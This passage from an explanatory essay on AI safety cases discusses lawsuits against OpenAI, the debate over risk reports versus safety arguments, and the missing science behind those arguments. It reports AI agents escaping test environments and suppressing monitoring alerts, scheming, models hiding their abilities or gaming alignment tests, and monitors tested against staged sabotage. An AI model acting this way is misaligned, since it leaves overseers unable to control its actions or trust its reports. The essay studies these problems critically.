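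One weakness of this reply is that the advocacy groups supported a bill with a standards commission, whereas OpenAI announced its support after the commission had been removed. OpenAI may have supported the earlier version too, but its statement isn't evidence that it did. Capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, remains unproven because nobody has shown that the companies caused the change. There is a much stronger case that the laws are too weak, and it doesn't depend on who wanted them that way.

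The companies' response to the November recommendations will be better evidence of their motives. A company risks very little by supporting a voluntary audit, but a state-assigned auditor applying a state-written standard could stop it from releasing a model. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's discussion of independent evaluation, but that statement does not commit it to supporting either measure. If OpenAI and Anthropic back both measures in the legislature, it will be much less plausible that they want only rules they already satisfy.

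### The states' suits against OpenAI

Consumer law, by contrast, lets a company decide what to claim about safety, but the claim must not mislead the people who rely on it. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, including dangerous medical advice and responses that reinforce delusions.

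The states also allege that OpenAI misled people about whether it had tested the chatbot adequately, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. That could be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT is unsafe in general, because a court can read the company's records to decide whether it ran the tests it described. Deciding whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers would require the court to weigh millions of conversations and disagreements among experts.

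The states' second legal theory is public nuisance. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of exposing residents to risks to their health and safety. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone. A company can avoid a deception suit by saying nothing, but silence is no defence if a court finds that the product itself is a nuisance.

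The states want civil penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and orders against misleading safety claims. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. Nobody has a reliable way to show this, so strictly enforcing such an order would in effect ban OpenAI from developing these models. If a court accepted weaker proof, it would be endorsing the kind of premature safety claim that the states are suing over.

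OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that no system is perfect. In August OpenAI had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, and some of the allegations may concern events before then. The states don't accept that the new safeguards make ChatGPT safe enough. The cases appear to be at an early stage. They were seven weeks old when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) discussed them in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* on 4 December.

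### California's suit over the Hugging Face breach

California filed its own suit against OpenAI on 16 November, and this one is more relevant to safety cases. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) also reports his allegation that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI did give that assurance, it had told the public a version of its own mistaken belief that the test environment was isolated.

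Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky. Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published since the breach. The comparison with other companies might help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. It helps less against the charge of deception, because a company that promises constant oversight has to provide it, whatever other companies do.

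The suit has already given the public new information. California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed. The attorney general's office learned this by asking questions that a customer or journalist couldn't force OpenAI to answer. But the office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and answering its subpoenas mostly with public material. No court has tested the allegation about lost control, and it is hard to judge from the number alone how serious the incidents were.

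A federal investigation is also under way. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so the breach can't have been the original reason. The FTC can open an inquiry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and can close it without bringing a case.

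The FTC's usual legal theory would suit safety claims based on immature evidence. The agency enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and since the 1980s it has told advertisers that they need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company can therefore be at fault for claiming that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, even if the claim turns out to be true, because the company claimed to know something it didn't. Applying the rule to frontier AI would require someone to decide how much testing counts as reasonable.

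### The Pieces settlement

Texas challenged a numerical safety claim made by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a generative AI product for summarising patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its software almost never invented something seriously wrong about a patient. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. The company settled in September 2024, denying wrongdoing and paying no penalty.

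The figure would have been very hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule from the section on benchmarks, Pieces would have needed roughly 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without one severe error to support a rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence. Someone competent would also have had to check each summary against the patient's record. The claim's meaning also depended on how "severe" was defined, since a company can lower its rate of severe errors by calling fewer errors severe.

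Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such figures, it must explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor support the claim. A hospital that reads "one in 100,000, based on 2,000 summaries reviewed by our own staff" can see that the evidence is too weak. Stein-Perlman wanted the same from AI companies' capability reports, and Texas obtained it from one company without first solving any scientific problem. But Pieces could also comply by no longer advertising a number.

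### More accurate claims, or fewer

After these suits, a lawyer might advise an AI company to replace "one in 100,000" with "highly accurate", and "constant oversight" with "we take safety seriously". American courts often treat vague boasts as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable customer would take as a statement of fact. Vaguer wording therefore lowers the company's legal risk, but it is less useful to everyone else. OpenAI's response to California, for example, included the sentence "We take misalignment seriously", which would be very difficult to prove false.

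Candid reports carry a similar risk. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cited the company's admission that agents inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Another company that finds a similar problem may now hesitate to publish it, and might ask its staff to write less down, which would make risk reports less useful.

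There is little direct evidence on how liability affects what AI companies claim, because the suits are recent and Pieces is a single case. Research on American shareholder lawsuits offers a discouraging comparison. Rogers and Van Buskirk, in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (2009), studied 827 cases in which investors sued companies over their disclosures. They found no sign that the companies responded by disclosing more or better information, and on average the companies told investors less than before.

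A forecast of next quarter's profit differs from a claim about a model's safety, and a company that has already been sued may behave differently from one that only fears a suit. The study also can't count the false claims that fear of lawsuits kept other companies from making. If an AI company drops an unsupportable claim to have ruled out a risk, its customers lose nothing of value, and some may go back to checking the model's output. Customers do lose something if the company stops publishing test results or incidents.

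The obvious remedy is to punish misleading claims and also make some disclosures compulsory, so that companies can't simply say nothing. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and Newsom's experts want to shorten that to 48 hours. They also want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company would prefer not to disclose.

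## Should researchers argue for safety now or first build the tools?

Most people who work on AI safety cases agree that nobody can yet write a sound one for a very dangerous system, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want developers to write the best argument they can today, because the attempt exposes gaps and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Others want developers to publish evidence of danger instead, or researchers to work on the science that a good argument would need.

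### How writing the argument affects its authors

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who have to write a safety case will end up defending the model. Leveson has the same worry about engineers, but Greenblatt thinks the problem would be worse at AI companies because they would probably proceed even if the argument failed, and would want the document to make them look good. He prefers risk reports that gather incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and the strongest arguments on both sides. These reports wouldn't have to state how high the risk is.

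This objection assumes that a document's purpose changes what people put in it. A commenter on the Redwood Research post doubted that researchers would write more about extreme dangers just because the document had a new name. If the commenter is right, changing the format would achieve little, because pressure from employers matters more. Greenblatt accepts that companies might play down their problems in a risk report too. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August suggests that the format has some effect, but this is only one rating from one company.

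Joshua Clymer, the lead author of an early framework for AI safety cases, found that the exercise clarified his thinking, and he expects most of the value of safety cases to come from this. His example is a failure too rare to appear in tests. Suppose one conversation in a million turns a model against people, and the model then repeats whatever persuaded it to all the other copies. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this. If customers hold ten million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day, and a single case may be enough to turn all the copies. Clymer concluded that developers may need to run a mix of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. He says he wouldn't have thought about this if he hadn't been considering how to make a complete safety case.

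Someone told to list the ways a model could cause a disaster might have had the same idea. But Clymer had a specific reason to look for rare failures, because his conclusion had to cover all use of the model and his evidence covered only the tests. An author who only compiles evidence has no conclusion to compare it with. However, a researcher thinking about safety cases in general is free to conclude that one fails, while an employee with a release date may not be.

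Buhl and colleagues describe a similar benefit for whole organisations. If a developer's safety case records which claims depend on which evidence, the developer can see which claims no longer hold when someone breaks a safeguard after release. Two people who disagree about a model can also find the step in the argument they disagree on. This works only if the safety case contains the real reasons for the decision. If executives decide to release a model and then ask for a safety case, reviewers will find gaps in an argument that nobody used to make the decision.

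### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a company tests a model for two weeks and the results are inconclusive. If the company has to show that the model is safe, it has failed, and people will ask why it is going ahead. But if critics have to show that the model is dangerous, the company can go ahead, and it can make this outcome more likely by testing less thoroughly. Buhl and colleagues want the burden on developers partly for the practical reason that developers know far more than regulators about their own systems.

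Greenblatt raises this objection to his own proposal and agrees that developers should carry the burden. But he expects that if outsiders concentrate on safety cases, developers will write bad ones. He doubts that the complaint "that safety case was poorly done" would ever persuade anyone to take drastic action, though he thinks clear evidence that a model was sabotaging its developer's work might. So he worries about researchers building tests that would strengthen a safety case if a model passed, but that nobody would act on if it failed.

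Most of his objection depends on his prediction that nobody will force companies to stop. If a public agency could block a company from training or releasing a model until it made an adequate argument, a bad safety case would have consequences, and much of his objection would no longer apply. The record so far supports his prediction, since OpenAI's known pauses in 2026 resulted from incidents and test results.

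Relying on evidence of danger works only if the evidence arrives before the disaster, and a model that can hide its abilities might give no clear warning. A risk report full of inconclusive results could then reassure readers, unless they already believed that the company had to prove the model was safe.

Although Clymer found safety cases useful, he would also rather have near-term policy require risk reports. Risk reports take less work and would restrict developers less, so he thinks legislators are more likely to accept them.

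### Whether a full argument could be ready in time

Greenblatt thinks a high-assurance safety case would have to show that a company's AI has something like a less than 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. He thinks companies have less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts. They would have to protect the model from the world's most capable intelligence services and rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

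Even if all the research on scheming turned out well, Greenblatt can imagine his estimate falling only to about 3%. A company would then need to show that the risk was about twelve times lower, perhaps with evidence that its monitoring would stop a scheming model. He thinks there is a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction of this kind would be infeasible at an acceptable cost. These are one researcher's guesses, and he says estimates of scheming depend heavily on people's prior beliefs. But with an estimate half as high, 1.5%, a company would still need a sixfold reduction.

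Greenblatt also thinks that a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause when it lacks a safety argument, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from less careful rivals. This reasoning fails if rivals would pause too, or if the company is less responsible than it believes. In either case, the missing argument is a good reason to pause. Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way about themselves, which makes it hard for outsiders to give the reasoning much weight.

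Lucas Teixeira and colleagues think the obstacle is a lack of basic science, not just a lack of time. In *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, they compare writing an AI safety case to estimating the risk of a nuclear reactor without understanding nuclear physics. American reactor designers have to show that a new design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. They list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the safety systems. For example, if a cooling pipe broke once in 100 years, and the emergency and backup pumps each failed independently one time in 100, this sequence would damage the core once in a million years.

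Engineers can get numbers like these from physics, component tests and operating records. An AI developer would need to know how often a model attempts sabotage, how often the monitor misses it and how often staff then miss it too. Nobody knows how often a new model will attempt sabotage. The two miss rates may not be independent, because a model clever enough to fool the monitor may also fool the staff.

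Researchers may be able to make some safety claims before they understand how models work. Doctors have used many drugs safely without knowing how they worked, because clinical trials showed what the drugs did. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the comparison with trials to argue that strict standards of evidence can make claims more reliable even though no trial covers every patient. Unlike a drug, however, a model might behave differently because it is being tested. Trials without theory may therefore be good enough for narrow claims about weaker models, but much less so for claims about a model that can tell it is being tested.

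*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives another reason not to wait. Its contributors agree that critical research remains to be done, but they also note that, for years, researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and known how to prevent them. Market incentives had not been enough to make companies prevent them. Companies can check that existing safeguards such as filters are switched on without a theory of deep learning.

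Teixeira and colleagues want to keep safety cases and use a future safety case to guide basic research by showing which questions someone needs answered. Their model is the development of radio transmitters in the Second World War, when physicists and engineers worked on the same device while thinking about it in very different ways.

### Evidence before claims

By September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, many people wanted outsiders to verify AI companies' safety commitments. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thought verification should not come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that most of the companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine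 human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risks and look for ways to test them, instead of going through a company's safety case line by line. Legal and social barriers make it hard for rival companies to share details privately, but publication would let them copy practices that work. It would also let scientists who don't profit from faster AI contribute, and let everyone judge whether the investigators had done a good job. Cotra eventually wants shared technical standards for the whole industry, but she doesn't think anyone knows enough yet to write them.

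Her argument depends on investigators being able to find the important evidence without a claim to test. Sometimes they can, as they did after the Hugging Face breach. But METR's most useful objections to Anthropic's reports were to specific claims, such as that a model couldn't replace a junior researcher. Without a claim, a company can publish a thousand pages of results and leave readers to guess which ones it relied on. Perhaps researchers should investigate openly while nobody knows what the dangers are, then argue for precise claims once a company has to make a decision.

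Cotra's argument also depends on companies releasing the evidence. Weeks after her essay, METR published its investigation of Anthropic's research speed with most of its most informative evidence redacted. Publishing evidence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. He classified the papers himself, and with a sample of only ten, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for research that people may use to decide whether a model is safe.

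### The missing pieces

The research that would have to come first supports different steps of a safety argument, and none of it is finished.

If a model passed a validated test, meaning one with a known miss rate, its developer could conclude that the model probably lacks the flaw. Researchers can estimate a miss rate by training models to have a hidden flaw and counting how many the test catches. If it caught all 20 of 20 such models, researchers could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below about 14%. In the first section's example, passing this test would cut the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to at most about 3.5%. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Tests for specific weaknesses are probably the most advanced part of this programme, yet developers still rely on many tests whose miss rates nobody has published.

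The next step, inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in tests, would need a science of how behaviour generalises. A developer can report how a model behaved on 10,000 tasks, but has no accepted theory of which other tasks the model will treat the same way. When researchers tuned models to sound warm, the models also produced more conspiracy theories, which the researchers hadn't asked for. OpenAI's admission in December 2026 that alignment is difficult to measure suggests that such a theory is still some way off.

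Clymer's most ambitious proposal depends on this science. He thinks people could come to trust a superintelligent system in steps. They would first establish that they can trust one model with a certain range of tasks, including building and checking a more capable model, which would then do the same for its successor. If each of ten steps had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that all ten would preserve it is about 90%. Clymer thinks developers could reach more than 90% confidence with a couple of years of careful research, though he expects many people to disagree.

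Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would support the claim that a well-behaved model isn't hiding its aims or abilities. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues called the field nascent and noted that even developers lacked a mechanistic understanding of their systems. Researchers have since used interpretability methods in experiments, including one in which Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a company could gather all four lines of evidence in Anthropic's August 2026 argument against pervasive misalignment without knowing how its models work inside. Greenblatt thinks simpler interpretability methods might help a great deal but would be hard to trust, because researchers can't test them on a model they know is truly scheming.

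Finally, a developer has to combine its evidence into a judgement about the whole system, which requires some way to quantify confidence. Barrett and colleagues learned from the cyber template that the arithmetic is easy compared with finding numbers to put into it. Navaie audited eight alignment papers and found almost no structured accounts of uncertainty, such as a list of open doubts with an estimate of the remaining risk. Improving the formulas won't help much until better tests and theories supply the inputs.

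Some developers hope that AI models will speed up this research. In Greenblatt's optimistic estimate, the models could add the equivalent of six years of work before the most capable systems arrive. But five of those years would come from models so capable that someone would first have to show they weren't sabotaging the research.

### What AI researchers left out of the method

Safety engineers have a different complaint. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have taken the name of the safety case and left out much of the method. The success of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power is the usual reason for using them in AI, but it is no reason to expect the same results if AI researchers don't use the same techniques.

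The cyber template offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel attack, but no argument explaining why the evidence supports that claim. Clymer's framework suggests turning good arguments into fixed standards, although engineers are supposed to revise a safety case throughout a system's life. It also proposes that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, an idea that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected.

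Feakins and colleagues would have developers start a log of hazards during design. Developers would try to remove each hazard, then make it less likely or less harmful, and then record what risk remained and who had accepted it. If the hazard was that a model could help someone make biological weapons, they might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse and then add further safeguards, noting after each step what could still go wrong. Greenblatt wants developers to collect evidence of risk instead of arguing for safety. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect such evidence throughout development. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) similarly recommends that developers keep long-established safety norms and consider a system's social setting as well as its technology.

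The reply is partly convincing. An engineer who keeps a log of hazards has a reason to look for new ones, though the company still decides which to accept. But the method works best when engineers know what each design decision does. An engineer can calculate the effect of thickening a turbine blade, but a developer who filters training data can't be sure what the model will infer from the rest. Feakins and colleagues' example of reducing a risk is a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could put those figures in its log, but they come from tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

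The usual rule for accepting a risk is also hard to apply. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop making improvements when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite. They suggest that the rule eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. No cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. If the harm is finite, someone has to estimate its size, and companies would probably choose a figure that let them continue.

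### Whether the decision-maker understands the argument

A good safety case is of little use to a manager who doesn't understand it. In the past, people had to understand a system to write a long safety case for it. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, this is no longer a safe assumption, because companies are in a hurry and AI models can write documents that look coherent. The paper proposes that decision-makers show their understanding separately from the safety case.

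The person who approves a release would write a short statement claiming to understand the decision well enough to make it. She would have to understand the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why she was facing that decision rather than another. For each, she should be able to explain it in her own words, follow the reasoning, predict what would happen if a piece of evidence turned out to be weak, raise objections, and say how the argument would have to change. She could rely on experts for parts she couldn't follow, but she would have to say so and explain why she trusted them.

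She would also list what she didn't understand and whether her decision depended on it. A manager may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. If her decision depends on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, justify relying on someone who understands it, or put off the decision. A reviewer might check her answers by asking her to defend the argument without an AI assistant, or by showing her a plausible but faulty argument written by one and seeing whether she notices the flaw.

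The researchers tried the method on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Using it led them to revise the system, the decision and the safety argument. For example, they questioned a promise to take the agent offline if it misbehaved, because its code might already be in robots the company had shipped. They also applied the method to the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone, to test it under much greater uncertainty. They designed tests for decision-makers but did not try them on any, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands from one who has prepared good answers.

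This would have helped with the Nimrod, since an adviser who hadn't read BAE's reports could not have explained them. It can't make weak evidence stronger, because a manager can understand a test that doesn't work. But she might then notice the problem, and she would have to describe it in writing before approving the release.

### Sketches that draw no conclusion

A developer can compromise between arguing now and waiting by writing the argument as a sketch, marking what is missing and leaving out the conclusion that the system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is labelled a sketch in its title, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published several sketches and templates. *Safety Cases Explained* recommends sketching as a way to find gaps and choose research topics. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers start with a sketch while still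 designing a system, and keep records of the evidence they will need later.

The table shows what a sketch might look like for an invented AI agent that writes code for its own developer.

| Claim the argument needs | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not sabotage code in tests | No sabotage in 3,000 tasks | The share of sabotage that the tests miss |
| It will behave the same way in real work | The test tasks resemble real work | A way to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks |
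| It is not hiding its aims | Its written reasoning reveals none | A method shown to find hidden aims |
| Monitors would catch any sabotage | They caught 18 of 20 staged attempts | Attempts as skilful as the agent's own might be |

A researcher can see from this which problems to work on. It also avoids much of the bias that worries Greenblatt, because its author succeeds by filling in the last column honestly. Greenblatt's own position is similar. He thinks developers should perhaps include a safety case in their risk reports for reviewers to criticise, and should say so when they can no longer argue convincingly that their systems are safe.

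The compromise depends on readers treating a sketch as only a sketch. There seems to be no direct study of whether they do, and the indirect signs aren't good. Feakins and colleagues question other AI researchers' reading of a British military standard, which was that testing can stop once someone confirms a single compelling safety case. They also note that the *International AI Safety Report* picked up the suggestion about risk cases, which Clymer's paper had made only briefly. If specialists overlook the qualifications, a minister or a customer probably will too. In less than two months, OpenAI went from calling safety cases an aspiration to saying that it had introduced them.

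Readers may also learn to skip warnings because they are so common. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot included a serious discussion of their limitations. And while Buhl and colleagues tell decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases, a manager with a release date and only one document about the risks will be tempted to rely on it.

Researchers could test whether marking the gaps in a sketch changes officials' decisions. They could give one group a version with the gaps marked and another group the same sketch without the marks, then ask each group whether it would approve the system. If the answers were similar, marking the gaps would be doing little good. A better sketch might leave the conclusion blank and require the person who approves the release to write and sign it next to the list of what is missing.
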